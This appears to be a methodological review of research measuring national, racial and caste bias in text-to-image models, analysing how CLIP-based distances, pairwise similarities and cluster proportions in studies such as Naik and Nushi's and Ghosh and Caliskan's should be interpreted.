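The results appear as 12 heat maps, one for each combination of category and model, with a row for each situation and a column for each country. In Stable Diffusion's row for weddings, naming the United States barely moved the average embedding, by a distance of 0.02, while naming Nigeria moved it much further, by 0.33. The distance was 0.06 for Russia, 0.07 for Germany, 0.08 for Brazil and Australia, 0.10 for Mexico, 0.11 for Colombia, 0.18 for China, 0.27 for India and Papua New Guinea, and 0.29 for Ethiopia.

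All 12 distances in a row are measured from the same default images, so comparing them with each other is reasonable. Comparing distances across rows is harder because some subjects vary more than others, which changes the scale of the distances. Averaging a country's distances over many rows reduces the influence of any one odd row, although rows with large distances still count for more. The table below gives these averages, calculated from the rounded values in the heat maps.

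| Country | DALL-E 2, 8 events | Stable Diffusion, 8 events | DALL-E 2, 64 situations | Stable Diffusion, 64 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.060 |
| Germany | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.075 | 0.084 |
| Australia | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Russia | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| Brazil | 0.093 | 0.156 | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Mexico | 0.114 | 0.136 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
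| China | 0.106 | 0.174 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Colombia | 0.115 | 0.201 | 0.108 | 0.140 |
| India | 0.119 | 0.260 | 0.134 | 0.178 |
| Nigeria | 0.210 | 0.330 | 0.178 | 0.228 |
| Ethiopia | 0.236 | 0.278 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.231 | 0.275 | 0.220 | 0.228 |

Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea have the three largest averages in every column. The two models also rank the 12 countries similarly for events, with a rank correlation of about 0.91, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model.

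The order at the top is less stable. The United States is clearly closest to Stable Diffusion's defaults across the 64 situations, but in DALL-E 2 it comes fifth, behind Germany, Brazil, Russia and Australia. For DALL-E 2's events, the difference between the United States and Brazil is less than 0.01, and eight of the 12 countries come first or tie for first in at least one of the eight rows. It would be fair to say that in DALL-E 2 eight countries lie fairly close to the default, India somewhat further away, and three much further, which is a weaker claim than saying that its defaults look American.

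Naik and Nushi also counted the table rows in which each country had the smallest distance. Germany had the highest count for DALL-E 2, and the United States had the highest for Stable Diffusion. This method gives a country full credit even for a tiny lead. In DALL-E 2's classrooms, for example, only Germany is counted, with a distance of 0.01, although Russia and China are at 0.02. The researchers' own accounts differ slightly, probably because they summarise the same tables in different ways. The paper names Australia, Germany and the United States as the best represented in events, whereas Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens*, a short article about the study, names Germany, the United States and Russia as closest overall.

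### When the default resembles the country

Some rows fit Naik and Nushi's reading, in which a small distance means that the default images look like the country. For Stable Diffusion's kitchens, the distance is 0.01 for the United States, 0.05 for Australia and 0.06 for Germany, but 0.34 for Nigeria and 0.37 for Ethiopia. The larger distances show that the model reacts to place names in kitchen prompts, so the small American distance means that a kitchen with no location already looks like what the model draws for an American one. DALL-E 2's protests show the same pattern, with distances of 0.02 for the United States and 0.27 for Ethiopia.

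Looking at the images directly supports this reading for a few subjects. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 tended to draw American flags when asked for "a photo of a flag". Flags are a useful test because a viewer can usually identify the country without measuring distances between embeddings. Porikli and Porikli found that images of "people getting married" from FLUX.1, a newer open model, tended to show Western settings and white couples.

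Even in these cases, the default resembles the model's idea of the country, which may be narrow. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) used the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare images for the bare prompt "USA" with images for individual American states and their capitals. For one version of FLUX.1, New Jersey was the closest state at 332, while Hawaii scored 2,595. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Illinois scored 414 and Arizona 3,353. Both models drew the country mainly as a city. If the same was true of the older models, a small distance to "a street in the USA" would be weak evidence that the default resembles streets in Arizona.

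### When the model ignores the country

A distance is also small if the place name has no effect on the images. Stable Diffusion's distances range from 0.00 to 0.03 for gyms and auditoriums, and from 0.00 to 0.04 for shopping malls. Read literally, these figures would mean that the model's default gym represents all 12 countries almost perfectly. Papua New Guinea (0.03) would be better represented in Stable Diffusion's gyms than the United States (0.05) is in DALL-E 2's.

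Gyms may look much the same everywhere, which would explain the result without any fault in Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2's gyms did not all look alike, since its distance for gyms in Papua New Guinea is 0.35, but it might have exaggerated the difference. The study's results for occupations give some reason to suspect that Stable Diffusion was ignoring words in the prompt. When Naik and Nushi asked it for "a male administrative assistant", 60% of the images showed women, as did 53% for "a male receptionist". They concluded that it ignored such details more often than DALL-E 2 did. They ran no similar check for countries, so it is unknown whether Stable Diffusion ignored "in Nigeria" as often.

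The problem can affect a single cell as well as a whole row. Stable Diffusion's offices have a distance of 0.34 for Ethiopia and 0.32 for Papua New Guinea, but only 0.05 for Nigeria. The model may have learned that Nigerian offices look like offices elsewhere, or it may have drawn its usual office when the prompt mentioned Nigeria. Either would produce the same distance. A researcher could tell them apart by checking how many of the images contain anything a Nigerian would recognise, or by comparing the images with photographs of real Nigerian offices.

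### When the location images are exaggerated

The distance can be large even if the default would suit the country well, because the location images may be caricatures. Naik and Nushi illustrate this with an office in Ethiopia. They compared both models' images with results from image search engines and found that the models made Ethiopia look much poorer than the search results did. The distances for this prompt are 0.21 in DALL-E 2 and 0.34 in Stable Diffusion.

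If most real Ethiopian offices look like those in the default images, the large distance mainly reflects the model's mistake about Ethiopia. A developer could reduce the distance by correcting the images of Ethiopia or by adding dilapidated rooms to the default images, and the score would improve equally either way.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found something similar for cars. It used Stable Diffusion 1.3, a close relative of the model that Naik and Nushi tested, to generate 250 images for each object and country from prompts such as "photo of a car in India". The generated Indian cars were mostly old and run-down, whereas real photographs showed much more variety. The difference was smaller for the United States. Where this difference occurs, it increases the distance for India in particular.

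Exaggeration can be measured directly, though it takes more work. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) asked a language model to list stereotypical features of each country. To test whether a generated image contains more of a stereotype than the country does, they scored how strongly each feature appeared in the image and subtracted its average score in real photographs of the same activity. The image's exaggeration score is the largest of these differences, or zero if none is positive.

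In newer commercial systems, some of the exaggeration enters when a language model rewrites the user's prompt before passing it to the image model. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this hidden step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. The rewritten prompts added "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt, and "sombrero" and "cactus" for Mexico. To test the effect on the images, they fed original and rewritten prompts from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 to two open models that have no rewriting step. They had another model describe the images and measured how far the descriptions for a country were from those for the default.

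Rewriting increased that distance for all four tested countries with one image model, and for three of the four with the other. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only after the rewriting. India was a partial exception, because the image models added items such as bindis and curry even without it. The experiment shows that exaggeration can raise a distance, since the image model stayed the same and only the wording changed.

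### Rows that do not fit the ranking

DALL-E 2's birthday parties reverse the usual order. Colombia has a distance of 0.01, Mexico and China 0.02, Nigeria 0.05 and the United States 0.08. This probably doesn't mean that the model's default birthday party is more Nigerian than American, especially as Stable Diffusion has 0.31 for Nigeria and 0.02 for the United States. Nine of the 12 distances in DALL-E 2's row are 0.05 or less, so most of the country names may have had little effect on the images. The model may also have added flags or national colours in response to "USA", much as it did with adjectives. The paper does not show the images, so this is a guess. If it is right, the distances for Colombia and the United States don't show whose parties the model draws by default.

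Other American distances in DALL-E 2 are also surprisingly large. The distance for libraries is 0.16 for the United States and 0.01 for Brazil, and for daycares it is 0.17 for the United States and 0.03 for Germany. The strangest value is 0.31 for snacks in Australia, since no other country exceeds 0.19 for snacks. Stable Diffusion's distance for the same prompt is 0.03. Someone should look at the images before drawing conclusions from these distances.

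The word for a situation sometimes suggests a place. "Plaza" comes from Spanish, and DALL-E 2's default plazas are closest to Mexico, at a distance of 0.06, and Colombia, at 0.09, while the United States and Nigeria are both at 0.21. Its default villages are 0.03 from Russia and at least 0.13 from every other country. Stable Diffusion's default villages are closer to Colombia (0.08) and India (0.09) than to Germany (0.17) or Australia (0.23). If the English word "village" suggests a place that is poor or old-fashioned, these defaults may reflect the word more than any general tendency to depict a particular country.

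The contrast is sharpest for clothing. Stable Diffusion apparently represents Nigerian men much better when the prompt contains the word "ethnic". For "a man in a party dress", the distance is 0.54 for Nigeria, the largest in any of the tables, and 0.22 for the United States. For "a man in an ethnic dress", the distances fall to 0.17 and 0.06. The distances for women also fall, from 0.48 to 0.14 for Nigeria and from 0.25 to 0.06 for the United States.

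English speakers mostly use "ethnic dress" for clothes from outside the Western mainstream, so the default images probably contain such clothes already, and adding Nigeria to the prompt changes them less. The default and Nigerian images would then really resemble each other, although because of the prompt's wording. This explanation does not work for the United States, which has the smallest distance in both "ethnic dress" rows. More likely, the word "ethnic" had already determined the clothing and adding "in USA" made little difference, so small distances in the same row can have different causes.

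The "party dress" rows are also unusual because every country, including the United States, is far from the default. The same is true of "bars" in both models, with minimum distances of 0.13 in DALL-E 2 and 0.18 in Stable Diffusion. Without a location, "bars" could mean metal bars or chocolate bars, and naming a country makes drinking places more likely. For party dresses, adding a location might turn a studio photograph into a street scene. These changes happen whichever country the prompt names, and the smallest distance in a row roughly indicates their size, so the differences between countries in that row are more informative than the distances themselves.

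### Does DALL-E 2 represent every country better?

Naik and Nushi conclude that DALL-E 2's images "are generally more representative of all countries included in our study". The averages in the next table cover all 12 countries and only the 64 situations that both models share.

| Category | Situations | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 8 | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| Places | 24 | 0.109 | 0.101 |
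| Food | 7 | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| Institutions | 9 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| Community | 6 | 0.146 | 0.191 |
| Clothing | 10 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| All | 64 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

DALL-E 2 has the smaller overall average, but Stable Diffusion has the smaller average for places and institutions, which together make up more than half of the situations. By country, DALL-E 2's average is smaller for 10 of the 12. Australia has the same average in both models, and the United States is closer to the default in Stable Diffusion. So "generally" is a defensible summary of the numbers, but "all countries" is not.

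More seriously, the numbers don't measure the same thing in the two models. Part of Stable Diffusion's advantage in the places category comes from gyms and shopping malls, where the country in the prompt may have had no effect on the images. DALL-E 2's advantage is in events, community and clothing, where the pictures are mostly of people. Its prompts for these began with "a portrait of", which may have filled the frame with a face and left less room for streets, buildings and guests. The models may also differ in how varied their images are, which affects the centroids even after the cosine formula corrects for their length.

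Comparing gaps within each model avoids some of these problems. Over the 64 situations, Nigeria is 0.083 further from the default than the United States in DALL-E 2, and 0.169 further in Stable Diffusion. This is better evidence that Stable Diffusion treated the two countries more unequally than DALL-E 2 did, but it is not conclusive. A model whose images of Nigeria were harsher caricatures would have a wider gap even with the same default images.

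### Missing details and later evidence

Naik and Nushi published the study in August 2023 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Neither the preprint nor the published paper specifies which version of CLIP they used or how they calculated the distance. Neither links to code or gives a baseline for the distance between two batches from the same prompt.

The tables give some clues about the distance formula. For Stable Diffusion's gym images, the distances for four countries round to 0.00. If the similarity within each set were 0.7, two independent batches of 250 images from the same prompt would typically be about 0.05 apart in straight-line distance. For that distance to round to zero, the images would have to be nearly identical, or the sets would have to share their starting noise.

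Cosine distance explains the zeros more easily, but it doesn't easily explain the maximum of 0.54, which is about the average that Liang and colleagues found for unrelated single photographs. Squared straight-line distance would fit both ends of the range, and so might cosine distance with another version of CLIP. Until this is settled, it is safer to compare these distances with each other than with those from other studies.

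No one checked the geographic results by eye. Crowd workers labelled the gender, race and age of people in the images for occupations and personality traits, and their labels agreed well with the automated ones, but the evaluation of everyday situations was entirely automatic. This may be because, as Microsoft's article acknowledges, it is hard to tell exactly where a generated photo is set. People from the countries concerned could still have judged whether the images looked familiar, and Basu and colleagues' ratings from residents do not always agree with the order of the distances.

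There seems to be no exact replication on newer models, but two later studies are similar. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five newer open models with CLIP image embeddings. It clustered the images and compared how countries were distributed across the clusters, rather than relying on averages. Images from prompts that named no country were most similar to American ones, with a score of 0.892 (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.931). This was the highest similarity of any pair, followed by China and Korea at 0.888. Indian images were also often close to the no-country images, unlike in Naik and Nushi's results for Stable Diffusion.

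Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 with 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room". They compared each default prompt with versions for 31 combinations of country and language. They based their main ranking on the text of the rewritten prompts. The United States was closest to the default in all three systems, with average distances between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom and then Germany.

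They also calculated cosine distances between the images, using the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The distances tended to be larger where the rewritten text differed more, but the rank correlation was only 0.27 for DALL-E 3 and 0.28 for GPT-Image-1.5, against 0.50 for Imagen 4. Unlike Naik and Nushi's method, this one compares images prompt by prompt instead of averaging 250 of them, and its location prompts are in local languages while the default is in English.

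Finland, with prompts in Finnish, was the country furthest from the default in the rewritten text, at up to 0.47. All three systems kept adding snow, pines and birches to its prompts, even when the subject was advertising, politics or family life. Naik and Nushi's results might have led one to expect Finland, a rich European country, to be near Germany.

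## Comparing images of people pair by pair

Ghosh and Caliskan compared countries using generated images of people, in the same year that Naik and Nushi compared them mainly using images of weddings, kitchens and offices. Ghosh and Caliskan asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a front-facing photo of a person", then for the same kind of photo of a person from each of 27 countries. They averaged the CLIP similarities over all pairs of images instead of comparing centroids. Several later studies use the same method, including one on caste in India.

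### The default person in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Ghosh and Caliskan used 136 prompts. Four name no place and ask for a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. The others repeat these wordings for each of six continents and 27 countries. They generated 50 images per prompt with random starting noise, as an ordinary user would. The table shows how similar the images for "person" are to those for "person from" each place.

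| Continent | Continent prompt | Country prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.71 | UK 0.76, Germany 0.71, France 0.69, Italy 0.64, Russia 0.61 |
| North America | 0.68 | USA 0.77, Canada 0.68, Mexico 0.47 |
| Oceania | 0.64 | Australia 0.74, New Zealand 0.72, Papua New Guinea 0.31 |
| Latin America | 0.49 | Brazil 0.46, Colombia 0.46, Argentina 0.44, Peru 0.42, Venezuela 0.42 |
| Asia | 0.43 | China 0.47, Japan 0.47, Pakistan 0.44, India 0.43, Indonesia 0.40, Bangladesh 0.40 |
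| Africa | 0.41 | Nigeria 0.39, Ghana 0.39, South Africa 0.37, Egypt 0.35, Ethiopia 0.34 |

These values come from the paper's full table. Its abstract has the figures for Africa and Asia the wrong way round.

The countries fall into two groups, nine that score 0.61 or more and 18 that score 0.47 or less. When Ghosh and Caliskan looked at the images, they found light-skinned faces in the default set and the sets closest to it, and dark-skinned faces in the most distant sets. But the scores depend on how the model depicts each country. Argentina scores only 0.44, although many Argentines have European ancestry.

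The paper's title equates the default person with a light-skinned, Western man, but the evidence for "man" is weaker than the evidence for "Western". Images of the default person have a similarity score of 0.64 with images of a "man", 0.59 with a "woman" and 0.41 with a "person of nonbinary gender". Replacing "person" with "man" apparently changed the images more than adding "from the USA" did.

Each score is an average over 2,500 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because they come from only 100 images that each appear in 50 pairs. An odd background in one default image would affect all 50 of its pairs, so the average is less precise than one over 2,500 independent pairs. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Random error could easily reverse the order of Nigeria and South Africa, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between Russia and Japan.

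### Labels from human viewers

Ghosh and Caliskan also labelled pairs of images by eye, using five categories. "Very similar" corresponded to cosines of 0.63 to 0.80, "somewhat similar" to 0.51 to 0.63, "neither similar nor dissimilar" to 0.41 to 0.51, "somewhat dissimilar" to 0.28 to 0.41, and "very dissimilar" to anything lower. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

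κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If all five labels were equally common, chance alone would give 20% agreement, and a kappa of 0.84 would mean that the labels agreed about 87% of the time.

That agreement is high, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it is between two people or between people and the category that the cosine implies. In the second case, it matters whether the researchers set the category boundaries before they saw the labels, because fitting the boundaries to the labels would inflate the agreement.

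On either reading, the labels support the claim that images with a high cosine similarity look alike to people. They don't show what makes the images look alike, which could be the face, the clothes, the lighting or the background. They also don't show whether images of "a person from Ethiopia" look Ethiopian, which people who know Ethiopia would have to judge.

The categories also don't carry over to other studies. Liang and colleagues' unrelated photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, so portraits from 18 of the 27 countries were no closer to the default portraits than unrelated photographs are to each other. This is surprising for pictures that all show a face from the front. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found average CLIP similarities between 0.50 and 0.61 for ID-style portraits. Different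 versions of CLIP have different scales, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Black images and other weak points

Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that replaces an image with a black square when it detects sexual content. Ghosh and Caliskan found about 7 to 10 black squares per 50 images for women from some countries, including Colombia, Venezuela, Mexico and Egypt. They did not rerun any prompts, and they don't mention removing the squares before calculating similarities.

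Suppose that a share f of the location images is black, that the remaining images have an average similarity S to the default images, and that a black square has an average similarity b to them. The reported score is then

(1 − f)S + fb.

With 10 black squares out of 50, S = 0.47 and b = 0.30, the score falls from 0.47 to about 0.44. The value of b is a guess, but an error of this size could move a country past its neighbours in the ranking without affecting the main division between the two groups. The scores in the table above are probably unaffected, because a separate detector found no sexualised images for "person" or "man". The scores for women are more doubtful. The filter also removes the images that best show how the model sexualises women from these countries, so the remaining images understate the problem.

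Newer systems can instead refuse to return an image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test of stereotypes in generated images, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of their requests, mostly for prompts about race, religion and professions. Refusals don't add black squares to the average, but the remaining images may not be typical of what the model would draw.

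Separately, the scores for Papua New Guinea may be a copying error. "Person from Papua New Guinea" scores 0.31 with each of the corresponding prompts for a man, a woman and a person of nonbinary gender, while no other country scores below 0.44 for men or 0.47 for women. Taken literally, the model's person from Papua New Guinea resembles its man from Papua New Guinea no more than the default person does. The scores are also almost identical to a row in another table, which compares the four Papua New Guinean prompts with their defaults and has 0.31, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.31. Ghosh and Caliskan published their images, so another researcher could check the scores. Until someone does, Ethiopia's 0.34 is a safer example of a low score.

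Ghosh and Caliskan also report a variance for each set of images. It is below 0.01 for Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, and between 0.10 and 0.12 for the United States, Britain and four other rich countries. They take the low values as evidence of a uniform, biased depiction. But they don't define the variance, and the conclusion depends on the definition. If it is the variance of the cosines between images in a set, a low value only means that the cosines are close to each other. A set in which every pair had a cosine of 0.3 would have a variance of zero and still be very diverse.

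If the number is instead the total variance of the unit vectors, the within-set similarity is one minus that number, or about 0.99 for Papua New Guinea and 0.89 for the United States. The images of Papua New Guineans would be almost identical, which would strengthen the main result because variety within the set could not explain Papua New Guinea's low score. If the within-set similarity for the default is also 0.89, the cosine between centroids would be about 0.87 for the United States and 0.33 for Papua New Guinea.

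### A second reference set

A single similarity score has no natural zero, so *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) compares each set of images with two others. The images were generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and cover 135 nationalities. The default prompts name only a nationality, as in "a Bangladeshi person". The stereotyped prompts add an attribute that an earlier dataset, SeeGULL, links to that nationality, such as "poor", and the non-stereotyped prompts add one that it does not, such as "rich". Of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes, *ViSAGe* keeps the 385 that all three of its annotators thought an image could show.

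For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were more similar to the stereotyped images than to the non-stereotyped ones. Jha and colleagues call this tendency "stereotypical pull". The exceptions include Japanese, Moroccan, Gambian and Welsh people.

The algebra shows why the second set helps. Write d̄, s̄ and n̄ for the centroids of the default, stereotyped and non-stereotyped images. The difference between the two mean pairwise similarities is

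S(D, S) − S(D, N) = d̄ · (s̄ − n̄).

Subtracting n̄ from s̄ cancels anything the stereotyped and non-stereotyped images share, such as the portrait format or the model's usual style, and leaves a direction, in this case from "rich" to "poor". A similarity of 0.95 between images of Bangladeshis and images of poor Bangladeshis means little on its own, since any two sets of portraits from this model might score that high. If the similarity to images of rich Bangladeshis is lower, the default images lie closer to "poor".

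This reasoning works best when the two attributes are equally visible. "Sombrero" adds a large object to a picture, whereas "rich" may change very little. If a nationality's stereotype is "rich" and one of its non-stereotyped attributes is "sombrero", its default images will probably be closer to the stereotyped set even if the people in them look neither rich nor poor. Opposites such as "rich" and "poor" avoid much of this problem, but Jha and colleagues chose such pairs only for their illustrations.

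The table gives the results for some nationalities. The third column is the difference between the first two, and the last is the similarity between the stereotyped and non-stereotyped images.

| Nationality | Default and stereotyped | Default and non-stereotyped | Difference | Stereotyped and non-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudanese | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.961 |
| North Korean | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.002 | 0.956 |
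| Ethiopian | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.012 | 0.945 |
| Nigerian | 0.935 | 0.902 | 0.033 | 0.891 |
| Japanese | 0.882 | 0.911 | −0.029 | 0.855 |
| Canadian | 0.944 | 0.813 | 0.131 | 0.836 |
| Australian | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.793 |

The count of 121 gives North Korea's difference of 0.002 the same weight as Canada's 0.131. Canada's large difference is also weak evidence, because SeeGULL has only one visual attribute for Canadians, compared with 63 for Australians. The similarities are also very high. If 0.982 were an average over individual pairs, nearly all the South Sudanese images would have to be almost identical. Jha and colleagues describe the measure as pairwise, but they may have averaged the embeddings within each set first.

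They also conclude that the pull is stronger for countries in the Global South. The differences in the table don't show this. They base the conclusion mainly on the last column, where the stereotyped and non-stereotyped images of people from these countries are very similar. This similarity means the default images can't be much closer to one set than to the other. If the default images were identical to the stereotyped ones, the difference in centroid cosines would be only 0.04 for North Koreans, but 0.16 for Canadians.

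A high similarity between the two sets means that the added word hardly changed the images. The model may have depicted the rich Bangladeshi as poor, which is what Jha and colleagues mean by a pull, or it may have generated the same neutral portrait each time, regardless of both words. The similarity would be equally high in either case, so someone has to look at the images to tell which happened.

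Jha and colleagues had annotators look at default images for the 135 nationalities. The annotators marked stereotypical attributes about three times as often as randomly chosen ones. This is more direct evidence of stereotyping than the cosines, although the two don't always agree. For example, annotators marked stereotypes of the Japanese twice as often as random attributes, but by cosine the Japanese default images were closer to the non-stereotyped set.

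Dai and colleagues use better-matched prompts. Each of their scenes has a neutral version, a stereotyped version and an opposite version, such as "a mover", "a man mover" and "a woman mover". They drew the scenes from recorded stereotypes about gender, race, professions and other subjects. For images from Qwen-Image, a newer open model, the average CLIP lean towards the stereotype was −0.003, practically zero, across all 4,705 candidate scenes. The lean was 0.046 for the 1,831 scenes they kept, but they had chosen these because the neutral images looked stereotyped. The results suggest that prompts that leave something open don't always pull images towards stereotypes. This doesn't contradict the results of Jha and colleagues, since the model and most of the stereotypes are different.

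Dai and colleagues also measured how often the model overrode an explicit request. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the images that should have shown the opposite. A second AI model judged the images. These percentages distinguish a tendency to draw the stereotype from a general failure to follow the prompt, which a high similarity between two sets of images does not.

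Their method worked badly for nationality. In 86% to 93% of cases, the AI judges could not tell which of two nationalities the neutral images showed, and both explicit prompts succeeded in at most 7% of cases. A second reference set helps little if the difference between the two sets isn't visible.

### Caste within India

National averages can hide differences within a country. Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, applied the pairwise method to caste, the hereditary social hierarchy found in India and elsewhere in South Asia. He generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, so each comparison used 10,000 pairs drawn from only 200 images. The baseline prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person from India", and the other prompts added a caste. A second series added "at work" to the baseline and caste prompts.

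| Group in the prompt | Similarity to "Indian person" | Similarity when both prompts add "at work" |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Brahmins, Kshatriyas and Vaishyas are the higher castes. Shudras rank below them, while Dalits, once called "untouchables", and Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, are outside the four main castes. Ghosh concludes that the model's images present high-caste people as the normal Indians and mark only the others by caste. The scores fit that conclusion, but they would also be high if the model had not learned the word "Kshatriya" and generated its usual image of an Indian person. The study also has no baseline score for two batches of images from the same prompt.

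The Dalit score was 0.37 because 81% of the images showed groups, often at what looked like a protest, although the prompt asked for one person. With "at work" added to the prompt, the images showed single people, and the Dalit score rose to 0.44 while every other score fell. The gap between Dalits and Adivasis shrank from 0.21 to 0.02, so much of the original gap seems to come from the number of people in the picture. Showing Dalits mainly as protesters is still a stereotype, but it's a separate finding from a difference in faces or clothes.

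Colour may have had a similar effect on the Shudra scores, since 19% of the portraits and 27% of the pictures of people at work were in greyscale. A black-and-white photograph and a colour one can have different CLIP vectors even when the person looks the same. Ghosh mentions this possibility but didn't test it, which could be done by converting all the images to greyscale.

Ghosh's strongest evidence comes from looking at the pictures. In the "at work" series, the baseline and higher-caste images mostly showed people at desks or on chairs, with laptops or notebooks. The images for the lower groups showed people laying bricks, carrying loads or working on farms, and none included a laptop or notebook. Across all 800 images for these groups, he found no visible signs of wealth, not even a collared shirt. This pattern would be clear without similarity scores, but the scores show that it coincides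 with a large difference between the sets.

### High similarity as a sign of stereotyping

No one seems to have repeated the 27-country comparison on a current model. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) studies the default person in two newer commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, but measures gender and skin tone. Other recent studies use pairwise similarity to answer different questions.

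Ghosh and Caliskan treat a low score as a warning sign, because it means that a group is far from the default. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) treat a high score as the warning sign. They used SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, to compare images of, for example, a "person from Egypt" with images of a person from Egypt cooking, hiking or working. A high score suggested that the person wore the same stereotyped outfit whatever the activity. The average score was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, 0.74 for 13 countries in the Global South, and 0.88 for Papua New Guinea.

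The images fit this interpretation. Americans' clothing changed to suit the activity, such as aprons for cooking and polo shirts for golf, while Mexicans still wore sombreros and Papua New Guineans face paint. Indigenous Americans appeared in feathered headgear even when the prompt specified a cap.

The averages are less conclusive because they also depend on the variety among images of the same activity. If the American images had a within-set similarity of 0.40 and the activity made no difference, the score would still be 0.40. A country with a within-set similarity of 0.90 could score 0.74 even if the activity changed its pictures. Ghosh and colleagues could rule this out by publishing the within-set similarities. The number of images is also uncertain, since the main text gives 25 per prompt but the appendix describes two.

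Mucher and colleagues do include similarity within groups. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast with 150 prompts about American occupations, places and surnames, generating 100 images for each. An AI model sorted the people in the images by apparent race. They defined each group's homogeneity gap as the average similarity within the group minus its average similarity to other groups.

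For two groups A and B, the gaps are S(A, A) − S(A, B) and S(B, B) − S(A, B). Their sum is the squared straight-line distance between the centroids, so a group with varied images can still have a large gap if it is far from the other group. The difference between the gaps is S(A, A) − S(B, B), which depends only on how uniform each group is. Comparing the gaps is therefore more informative about homogeneity than either gap alone, although with more than two groups the similarities to other groups no longer cancel exactly.

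Mucher and colleagues calculated the gaps with CLIP and again with a network that encodes only faces. For people whom the AI model classified as Asian, Imagen 4 Fast had a gap of 0.106 with CLIP and 0.083 with the face network. They interpret this difference as a sign of uniform style more than uniform faces, but gaps from the two networks may not be on the same scale, so it is safer to compare groups within one network. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the face network gives a gap of 0.107 for people classified as white and 0.065 for those classified as Asian, so the group with the more uniform faces is not always a minority.

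## Comparing whole sets of images instead of their averages

A distance of 0.27 between the average embeddings of a default set and a country's images could mean that a fifth of the default images look like that country's, or that all of them have shifted slightly towards it. To tell which, a researcher has to keep the individual images and count how many are of each type. The studies below do this by clustering the images, classifying them, or checking how generated images are spread among real photographs.

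### Counting images in clusters

*Exposing Blindspots* compared images whose prompts named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States with images whose prompts named no country. The prompts covered 36 subjects, including snacks and soldiers, each in traditional, modern and unspecified versions. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large.

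For each model, the researchers reduced the CLIP vectors to two numbers per image with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then grouped the images with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each image to the cluster around the nearest centre. This gives the share of each country's images in each cluster, such as 60% in the first, 30% in the second and 10% in the third.

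The paper compares two such lists, p and q, by their cosine c and by their Jensen-Shannon divergence,

J = ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub>/m<sub>k</sub>) + ½ Σ<sub>k</sub> q<sub>k</sub> log(q<sub>k</sub>/m<sub>k</sub>), with m<sub>k</sub> = (p<sub>k</sub> + q<sub>k</sub>)/2.

With logarithms to base 2, J is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that have no cluster in common. The final score, called proximity, is the harmonic mean of c and 1 − J:

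h = 2c(1 − J) / (c + 1 − J).

Suppose the default images are split 60%, 30% and 10% across three clusters, and those of country C are split 10%, 30% and 60%. The cosine between the two sets of proportions is 0.21/0.46 = 0.46. The averages m are 35%, 30% and 35%, so the first sum is 0.6 log<sub>2</sub>(0.6/0.35) + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.35) = 0.286. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so J is 0.286 and the proximity is 0.56. The table adds two countries that are closer to the default.

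| Set | Images in each cluster, out of 100 | Cosine | Divergence | Proximity to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60, 30, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Country A | 50, 30, 20 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| Country B | 35, 30, 35 | 0.85 | 0.077 | 0.89 |
| Country C | 10, 30, 60 | 0.46 | 0.286 | 0.56 |

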